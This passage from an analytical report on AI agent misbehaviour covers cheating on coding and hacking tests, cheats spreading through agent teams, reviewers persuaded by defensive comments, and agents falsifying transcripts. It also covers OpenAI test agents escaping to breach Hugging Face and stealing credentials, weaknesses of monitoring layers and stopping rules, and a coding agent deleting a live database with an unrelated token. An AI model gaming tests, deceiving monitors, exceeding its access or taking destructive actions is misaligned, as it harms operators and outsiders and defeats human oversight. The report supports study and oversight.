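The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The jump from 4 to 94 per cent may be partly misleading, because the first cheats arose on their own, probably on the problems that were easiest to cheat on, where teammates were also more likely to cheat. Vaid avoided this bias in another experiment by planting the records. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where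 it could see an accepted cheat.

Luna's 44 per cent cheating rate before any cheat appeared probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. A company could easily write such a sentence without meaning to permit cheating.

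Vaid suggests two reasons why agents follow a teammate's cheat. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the code may show them a method that works. The audit note left the code unchanged and still cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent in that experiment, which supports the first explanation. The high remaining rate suggests that the method matters too. If so, the team should remove the cheat from its record as well as correct the label, though Vaid did not test this.

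Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the round after the cheat appeared, and 30 per cent three rounds later. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But among agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. This difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes, so restarting agents between tasks may help.

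Hu and colleagues studied another route to cheating, in which one agent had learned to cheat in training and its teammates had not. The teammates saw some of its successful code from other tasks before writing their own. With code from one cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5 per cent of attempts after three examples and 84.9 per cent after ten. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 per cent of first attempts, but when it failed a task and received the error messages, it cheated in 14.5 per cent of these cases with three examples and 24.9 per cent with ten.

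They also derived a formula for when cheats multiply as agents build on one another's successful code:

*R* = *k* · *θ* / *u*

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is its chance of passing honestly when none are. Honest passes reduce the share of cheats among the examples that the next agent sees. With five examples and a *θ* of 0.1, *R* is about 0.6 if agents pass honestly 80 per cent of the time, so cheats die out, but about 1.7 if they pass honestly only 30 per cent of the time, so cheats multiply. The formula does not apply when *u* is zero, but every success that an agent could copy is then a cheat.

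A team can also give a cheating agent more work. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, an orchestrator chose one of four coding agents for each task, based on the agents' earlier code and pass records. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an otherwise similar honest one, though the orchestrators themselves did not cheat. When another agent combined the work of four coders, the result often included cheats if no honest version had passed, but almost never if one had.

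### When the reviewer becomes another score

A reviewing agent should catch cheats that a simple test misses. But an agent that needs the reviewer's approval can also get it by persuading the reviewer that bad work is good. Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback made models' wrong answers more convincing without making the models more accurate. Training on a model's verdicts could have the same effect.

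Agents can also become more persuasive without further training. Hu and colleagues passed code containing another model's cheat along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Agents later in the chain more often added comments defending the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that a change was needed for compatibility with older software, and a monitor accepted the excuse even though the change contradicted the task.

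Reviewers in the experiments by Hu and colleagues blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the weak grader. A company should therefore withhold that result from reviewers until they finish. Even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions.

Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Their cheats would still have needed to pass review, so the final product might have been free of cheats, but the reviewer would have had many more to catch.

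### When cheating pays

The incentives can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a cheat that nobody catches earns 1. A check catches cheats with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *L*, and an agent that stops and reports the problem earns *r*. Cheating pays better than stopping when

(1 − *d*) − *dL* > *r*

If an uncaught cheat earns 1, a caught cheat loses 1 and the check catches 40 per cent of cheats, cheating earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Stopping is therefore better if it earns 0.3, but worse if it earns nothing.

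Stopping beats cheating when *d* is greater than (1 − *r*) / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the check has to catch more than half of all cheats if stopping earns nothing, but only more than 35 per cent if it earns 0.3. The weaker of two monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 42 to 50 per cent of cheats on realistic repairs. In this example, that is enough if stopping earns 0.3, but not if it earns nothing.

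Rewarding agents for stopping can also make them give up too early. If success earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success earns 0.2 on average, so an agent that gets 0.3 for stopping does better by not trying. Rewarding only correct reports of faulty tasks would solve this, but someone then has to know which tasks are faulty.

These sums matter even if an agent never does them, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores better on average. In a team, one agent that finds a way past the check can tell the others. If this cuts the chance of being caught to 10 per cent, cheating earns 0.8 on average, far more than a reward of 0.3 for stopping.

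Penalties also stop deterring an agent once it expects to fail anyway. In July, agents that had seen the hidden text believed that the scorer would disqualify them. Other agents recruited them for risky experiments by telling them that they had no score left to lose.

### Removing broken tasks

Developers can remove impossible tasks so that agents don't face tests that only a cheat can pass. To find such tasks in programming, they can run a known correct solution, and if it fails, something is wrong with the test. Zhong and colleagues used the same check to make sure that their software repair tasks really were impossible. They discarded 8.8 per cent of the tasks whose tests expected one wrong answer and 3.4 per cent of those with contradictory tests, because either the original solution or the unchanged code still passed.

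This check needs a correct solution, and OpenAI's models had not produced one for any of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks. Removing all of these tasks would discard the ones most likely to show that a new model had become more capable. OpenAI could instead keep them for a few closely watched runs and leave them out of large ones.

Faults also appear after developers have checked a task. For example, the agent that accidentally left a file in OpenAI's software store on 8 May had a task that was impossible only because it lacked internet access. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but, at its scale, cannot ensure that every one is solvable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes a similar case. A configuration mistake made one of the institute's security tests impossible, and the model being tested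 ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Removing broken tasks is sensible and takes little effort, but how much it reduces cheating is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with the broken tasks and one without, and comparing how often they cheat afterwards.

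### Letting agents stop

Agents will still meet some impossible tasks, so they need an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. The harness ended the run when an agent did so. On repairs with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly.

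The agents already had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. The main change was that stopping now ended the run, whereas before the harness kept returning the failed tests and prompting them to try again. An instruction to stop is evidently much less effective if the run continues anyway.

Agents in a team can still cheat when they have the option to abort. All of Vaid's agents could write ABORT, but most Luna agents still cheated once they had seen an accepted cheat. A report from one agent can protect the others, but only if they notice it. Placing a note in the record above an honest agent's code that it had aborted had almost no effect on cheating, which fell from 81 of 84 agents to 78. In another experiment, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

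After a chat warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the system had already accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work. A harness could do this by holding all results for a task as soon as one agent reports a fault, until a person has looked at the report. These experiments did not test this arrangement, and a mistaken report would delay everyone.

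### Grading how the work was done

Developers can make a grader harder to fool without examining the agent's methods. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find mistakes. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and restored most of their performance on the original tasks, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests. Vaid suggests letting agents work with visible tests but accepting their code only after it also passes hidden ones.

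Process grading also checks how an agent reached its result. For the agent that copied the hidden library, the grader would look at which files it had opened and reject the submission even though the program worked. Better tests cannot catch this kind of cheating because the result is correct.

The closest evidence on how agents respond to process grading comes from July, when agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym used it. This belief stopped them from simply submitting the hidden text, but it also led them to look for ways to deceive the supposed grader. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. These agents already had a strong habit of cheating, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how a model trained with process grading from the start would act.

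A process grader therefore needs a record that the agent cannot change. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts they received, but only in small tests. Comparing the transcript with records kept outside the sandbox, such as network logs, would make false entries easier to detect.

The grader also has to recognise cheating. The two monitors in ImpossibleBench, both Claude models, caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the realistic repairs. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, so reading it is not a reliable way to catch cheats either. Penalising suspicious reasoning can also teach models to conceal it.

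### Changing the instructions

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told the agent to meet the requirements and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were faulty, and not to write code just to get past them. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the worst instructions and 1 per cent under the best. The strictest instructions cut o3's cheating rate from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Stricter wording made much less difference on realistic repair tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent.

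*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. A detailed list of forbidden actions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in some cases for four models. The type of cheating also changed, from searching the web towards probing the test's own systems, so a lower rate may hide a shift to more harmful behaviour.

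Instructions during training have a different effect, because training can reinforce disobeying them. Hu and colleagues trained models under five sets of instructions that ranged from asking for cheats to forbidding them. Forbidding cheats delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. When models cheated despite this, their written reasoning often left out the cheats or presented them as legitimate.

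Inoculation prompting instead tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so a model that takes it is not also learning to break rules. This is meant to keep cheating from spreading into other kinds of misconduct. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

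The technique does not repair the grader, so training still rewards the cheat. The developer also has to remove the permission before anyone uses the model. Vaid's sentence about accepted code shows how much even an implied permission can increase cheating.

OpenAI's own plans focus on which behaviour training rewards. It is adding reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions across its reinforcement learning. It is also setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during a run. It has not reported how much either measure reduces cheating.

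### Current cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives recent rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

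AISI tested five models on security tasks that required finding hidden text without leaving the permitted area. A model read each run and marked attempts to cheat, so the cheating rates are minimum estimates. The rates come from *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

| Test | Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
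| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |
| AISI, security tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 11.4 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 |

The two tests use different tasks and models, so they cannot show whether cheating has declined since July. In Gray Swan's test, the differences between developers are too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two GPT-6.2 models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate. It thinks training methods matter a great deal, which fits the wide range in Gray Swan's results.

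These rates describe agents working alone, and a low rate can still produce many cheats in a large group. If each agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, independently of the others, a group of 100 has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one cheat. The consequences depend on whether the system accepts the cheat and whether other agents copy it, which the single-agent rate does not measure.

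Testing a model alone may not show whether it is safer than another model in a team. AISI recorded slightly more cheating by GPT-5.5 than by Claude Opus 4.7, yet Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Luna cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone, but in nearly all cases after seeing an accepted cheat. Neither Vaid nor Hu and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A tester could study how these models behave in teams by planting one accepted cheat in a shared record and counting how many agents copy it.

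## Missed warnings: monitoring and shutdown at OpenAI

Better training and clearer instructions make cheating rarer, but with tens of thousands of agents running at once, some will still cheat. So OpenAI also depends on people noticing what its agents do and stopping them in time. In 2026, its staff had several chances to do this before agents broke into Hugging Face, the first about six weeks before the break-in. The table lists the main warnings from OpenAI's technical report and what staff did about each.

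| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A security tool's alert that agents were scanning the research network | Traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An outage of the software store, then signs that agents had taken control of it | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw |
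| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 (UTC) about unusual use of the store's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face logins in files that agents had saved | Contacted Hugging Face and linked the two events |

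### Noticing, understanding and stopping

OpenAI failed to act on warnings in three ways, on different dates: nobody saw the warning, the people who saw it misread it, or they did not stop the agents.

Detection failed during the attack itself. OpenAI reports no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July, although agents ran code on another company's servers for about two days in that period. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had begun before the break-in, and it came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Staff connected these attacks to the break-in when they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, a detail that *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) singles out. According to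 the technical report, Hugging Face had replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation, so it might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

In June, monitoring detected the agents' activity, but staff did not fully understand it. On-call staff correctly identified the message board and saw that agents were using the store to move through the network. They did not notice that agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before and created accounts there. Staff did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July, after the crash.

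They had an innocent explanation available, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and signs of an attack are normal during a run. A dangerous attack is also much easier to recognise afterwards. But the test does not involve scanning the surrounding network.

The leaders of the response also did not hear what the on-call staff had learned, and they rebuilt the store a week later without understanding the message board. Sun and colleagues found that agents ignored a reviewer's warning when the message no longer stated that work had to stop. Something similar may have happened between OpenAI's teams.

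It is harder to tell whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the agents. In June, the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not say who could have overruled them, or who approved the restart on 7 July. It now plans to clarify who may make such decisions, which suggests that this was unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report does not include any employee's reasoning. Without these details, it is hard to know whether staff need more authority to stop a run or a different rule for deciding when to stop one.

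*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, also points to gaps in governance as well as monitoring. That interpretation fits June better than July, when there was plenty for better monitoring to detect.

On 19 July, staff first tried to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took control of the machine that ran the secrets store at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, an agent solved the kind of task that the test had set. Part of the delay occurred because staff did not connect the alert to ExploitGym until later.

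Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work on the internal model's family, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down.

### Which safeguards were off

The agents in these tests ran without several protections that OpenAI's products include. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of them, such as the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, which would have prevented the agents from attempting the tasks at all. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, partly so that it could design suitable safeguards before their release.

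The agents also ran with short, generic instructions and without automated review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. More specific instructions and automated review could both lower a test score by keeping an agent from trying something, so leaving them out has a similar justification.

That justification does not extend to chain-of-thought monitoring. A monitor that only reads and raises alerts does not affect the score unless someone stops the run. OpenAI already had such monitors, but it used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and not on research runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. But the test was meant to find out what the model could do, and a developer that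 chooses its monitoring based on the result it expects will be least prepared for an unexpected one.

### Monitoring since August

OpenAI has extended monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitors check written reasoning and sequences of actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards.

A second kind of monitor reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally. According to Constantin, classifiers sample these at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20 per cent to the computing a run needs. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, and since 7 August it has applied them whenever Astra uses tools.

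*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in late October, describes four automated layers below the human response: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. An obvious reason to use such layers is to save compute. Probes need little of it and can cover everything, so the agent, which needs much more, has to examine only what seems suspicious.

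If each layer examines only what the one before it passes on, however, their misses add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe catches 95 per cent of dangerous runs, and the reviewer and the investigator each catch 90 per cent of those that reach them. The system then catches 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent. In return, false alarms become rare. If the three layers wrongly pass on 2, 5 and 10 per cent of harmless runs, only 1 in 10,000 reaches a person. With 100,000 harmless runs a day, that still means ten false alarms, which take five hours to clear at half an hour each.

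### What tests on a known incident can prove

OpenAI re-examined the July attack and reported that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have sent the security team an urgent alert, which staff must answer at any hour, more than a day before the breach. It also reported two results that it calls preliminary. Running agents with the harness and instructions from its products could cut attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and automated review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

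The monitoring result is useful mainly because a monitor that missed the July attack even in hindsight would be no use against the next one. The timing is also good. Agents first read files on Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier would have arrived before an agent posted the 14 Hugging Face logins on the message board. But the page might not have prevented the breach, since staff let the agents continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

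Catching one incident does not show how many others a monitor would catch. A monitor that catches only half of all incidents would still pass a one-incident test half the time. A monitor would have to catch 29 independent incidents in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 90 per cent of them. OpenAI also improved its searches of old runs for the behaviour seen in July after it knew what to look for. If it tuned the monitor in the same way, the monitor was always likely to succeed on July's runs.

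The July attack was also unusually easy to detect because so many agents took part. Suppose a monitor had only a 1 in 100 chance of catching each agent, independently of the others. It would miss a lone attacker 99 times out of 100, but it would have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one of the roughly 700 attackers in July.

OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate for any of the three safeguards. The automated reviewer's result means little without a count of the harmless actions it would also have held up, because a reviewer that flagged every action would have flagged the dangerous ones too.

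The tests of monitoring and automated review used recorded runs, in which the agents could not react. In a live run, a blocked agent may try another way, as agents did in July after OpenAI repaired the store. The test of the production harness and instructions is better in this respect because OpenAI measured how agents behaved under them. But how many agents would still misbehave after a hundredfold fall depends on how many would have done so before. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, a hundredfold fall cuts the number from 1,000 to 10. In July, one agent's post was enough to start the second message board.

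Newer models may also be harder to monitor than the ones that took part in July. Some of the July agents tried to falsify their own records, but they described this openly in their reasoning, where a monitor could see it. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decline in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. Activation probes could make up for some of this, because they do not need the model to write its plans down.

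Tests would be more convincing if they used attacks that the monitor's developers had not seen. OpenAI's October account lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. A drill could also time the whole response, from the start of a planted attack at three in the morning until the last agent stops.

### The new stopping rules

OpenAI's new procedure starts with a monitor's alert and ends with a decision to restart. The table shows how far along each step was when the technical report came out in August.

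| Step | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Defined triggers, such as unauthorised coordination between runs, decide how serious an alert is | In development |
| Notification | The system tells security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes | In use |
| Paging | The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the run | In use |
| 30-minute rule | Staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use |
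| No answer | Software ends the test if nobody responds within a short time | In development |
| Wider halt | Staff can stop every run of one kind across the company | In development |
| Restart | Designated people approve the return to normal | Roles not yet defined |

On 27 June, staff asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping, and decided that it wasn't. The new 30-minute rule would have required them to show that the alert was false. They could not have done so, because they had already confirmed that agents were using the store to communicate and move through the network.

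The 30-minute rule would also have helped on 19 July, if it had applied. Thirty minutes after the alert was 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But OpenAI describes the rule for alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, and that day's alert came from a separate security tool. Staff would also have needed to know which runs to pause. The planned tool for a wider halt is meant to help with this. Until it works, the rule depends on how quickly people can find the right agents.

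The definition of a false alarm matters because staff running a hacking test could accept that an agent had scanned a network and still dismiss the alert as expected behaviour. That would repeat the June decision under the label of a false alarm. Clear severity levels could prevent this if they listed the acts that require a stop regardless of the test's purpose. OpenAI's draft triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and to defeat another company's security controls, both of which happened in July.

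The technical report does not name anyone who may approve a restart. It lists that approval among the decisions the new procedure will assign, along with pausing a run and notifying outsiders. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume, including its lower-risk hacking tests. This was much stricter than its approach on 7 July, when tests resumed two days after staff found a break-in.

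Stopping early also disrupts less work. On 27 June, OpenAI could have ended one test run, but by August it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for concern, so the attack was only part of the reason for these pauses.

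### Stopping by default

OpenAI's procedure still needs someone to act, unlike a train's air brakes, which engage automatically when they lose pressure. Agents keep running while staff investigate. Until the planned termination software works, they also keep running if nobody answers the page.

These agents can do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, one of them first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 live Hugging Face credentials were on the message board, where any other agent could use them. If notification also takes up to 30 minutes, an agent could have about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause.

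A design closer to a true fail-safe would suspend a run as soon as a severe alert arrived and resume it only after a person had cleared it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of pausing, *C*, the probability *p* that the alert is real, and the harm *H* that agents would do while staff investigate. An immediate pause pays when

*p* · *H* > *C*

Suppose that only one severe alert in a hundred is real, that a real one would cause $1 million in harm, and that a half-hour pause costs $5,000 in idle computers. Continuing after a severe alert would then cost $10,000 on average, so pausing is cheaper despite the false alarms. When little is at stake, continuing is cheaper. OpenAI could therefore pause by default for the most severe alerts and leave the rest to human judgement.

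The monitor can also fail. In July, agents obtained credentials for part of the security monitoring system. OpenAI does not report that they disabled it, but another group of agents might. A run could be set to stop if it no longer received a regular signal from the monitor. The technical report describes automated checks that the controls are working, but does not mention ending a run when a monitor stops sending a signal.

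Stopping the agents does not undo what they have done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator rights. Someone has to remove what the previous agents left behind before agents are restarted. Responders began this cleanup on 20 July by deleting 22 administrator accounts and disabling 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

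### How late other incidents came to light

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Outsiders also made another OpenAI incident public. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence of roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history.

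OpenAI acknowledged a day later that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. The admission concerns disclosure rather than detection. Even when a company finds an incident quickly, other developers may be unable to learn from it if the company does not disclose it.

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. It came with six reports covering the previous six months, so some of the behaviour could have been almost half a year old when the public learned of it. Regular disclosure should shorten this delay, but the framework is voluntary and covers only what the company has found.

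OpenAI did stop one model promptly that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, so staff paused access and then used them to design new tests. The company published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its other agents to the Hugging Face attack. A small group of employees using a model can see what it does and loses little by pausing it, but nobody was watching most of the ExploitGym agents in that way.

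In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios does not date the hacks, so readers cannot tell from its report whether either company noticed sooner than OpenAI. The timing of the disclosures suggests that the attack prompted companies to re-examine their own tests or to publish what they already knew.

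These cases show that OpenAI's problem with internal testing was not unique. They don't show how often developers miss incidents, because incidents that outsiders discover become public, while a company may quietly handle the ones it catches early.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's monitoring also had gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the company's August disclosures included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

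Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after an action from measures that can block it, such as sandboxes, code reviews and some classifiers. It also treats reversible and irreversible harms separately. Reversibility matters for monitoring because checking a log an hour later can help someone restore a deleted file, but not undo a data theft. OpenAI's new monitors have the same limit unless they raise an alert early enough for someone to stop the agent.

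Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

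The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. OpenAI's hindsight tests could also give too favorable a picture, since the company chose which results to publish and no outside group has reported repeating the tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect or test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews. With that access, METR could plant a simulated attack and measure how long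 Anthropic takes to stop it.

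## Human approval and automated review: the PocketOS deletion and coding agents

Monitoring helps only if someone has time to act on an alert. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the deletion took nine seconds, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, watched it happen.

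### The deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to its job.

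PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also worked for everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent assumed the volume belonged only to staging, but it held the data customers were using. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion also removed the backups stored with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

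The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's later explanation can be plausible without matching what led it to act. The command the agent sent and the token it used are more informative.

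Crane published this account before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane also confirmed the recovery.

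The PocketOS deletion involved only one agent, but the same weakness is more dangerous in a team. Any agent that can read a file containing a token can do whatever the token allows, whatever the agent's own role. The insurer could bar its intake agent from the bank and still lose money if the payment agent's token was in a shared folder. Agents can also pass tokens on, as one did in July when it posted 14 Hugging Face logins on the message board. Even if the chance of an agent misusing a stray token is small on each run, misuse becomes more likely as the number of runs grows.

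### Four missing fail-safes

| Fail-safe | In April | Railway's response |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The token covered the whole account | Plans to make each token's level of access obvious |
| Confirmation outside the agent's reach | The API needed none | None announced for direct API commands |
| Delayed deletion | 48 hours on the website, none through the API | 48 hours for both |
| Separate backups | The customer's backups vanished with the volume; off-site copies survived | Backups also stay for a time after a deletion |

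Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a token for a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token for staging alone would have prevented this deletion, but it would have limited only where the agent could act, and PocketOS also wanted to limit which actions it could take. The only action-level permissions Abdelwahab mentions are for third-party apps.

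Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message or email to the owner. Crane also suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that as easily as a person.

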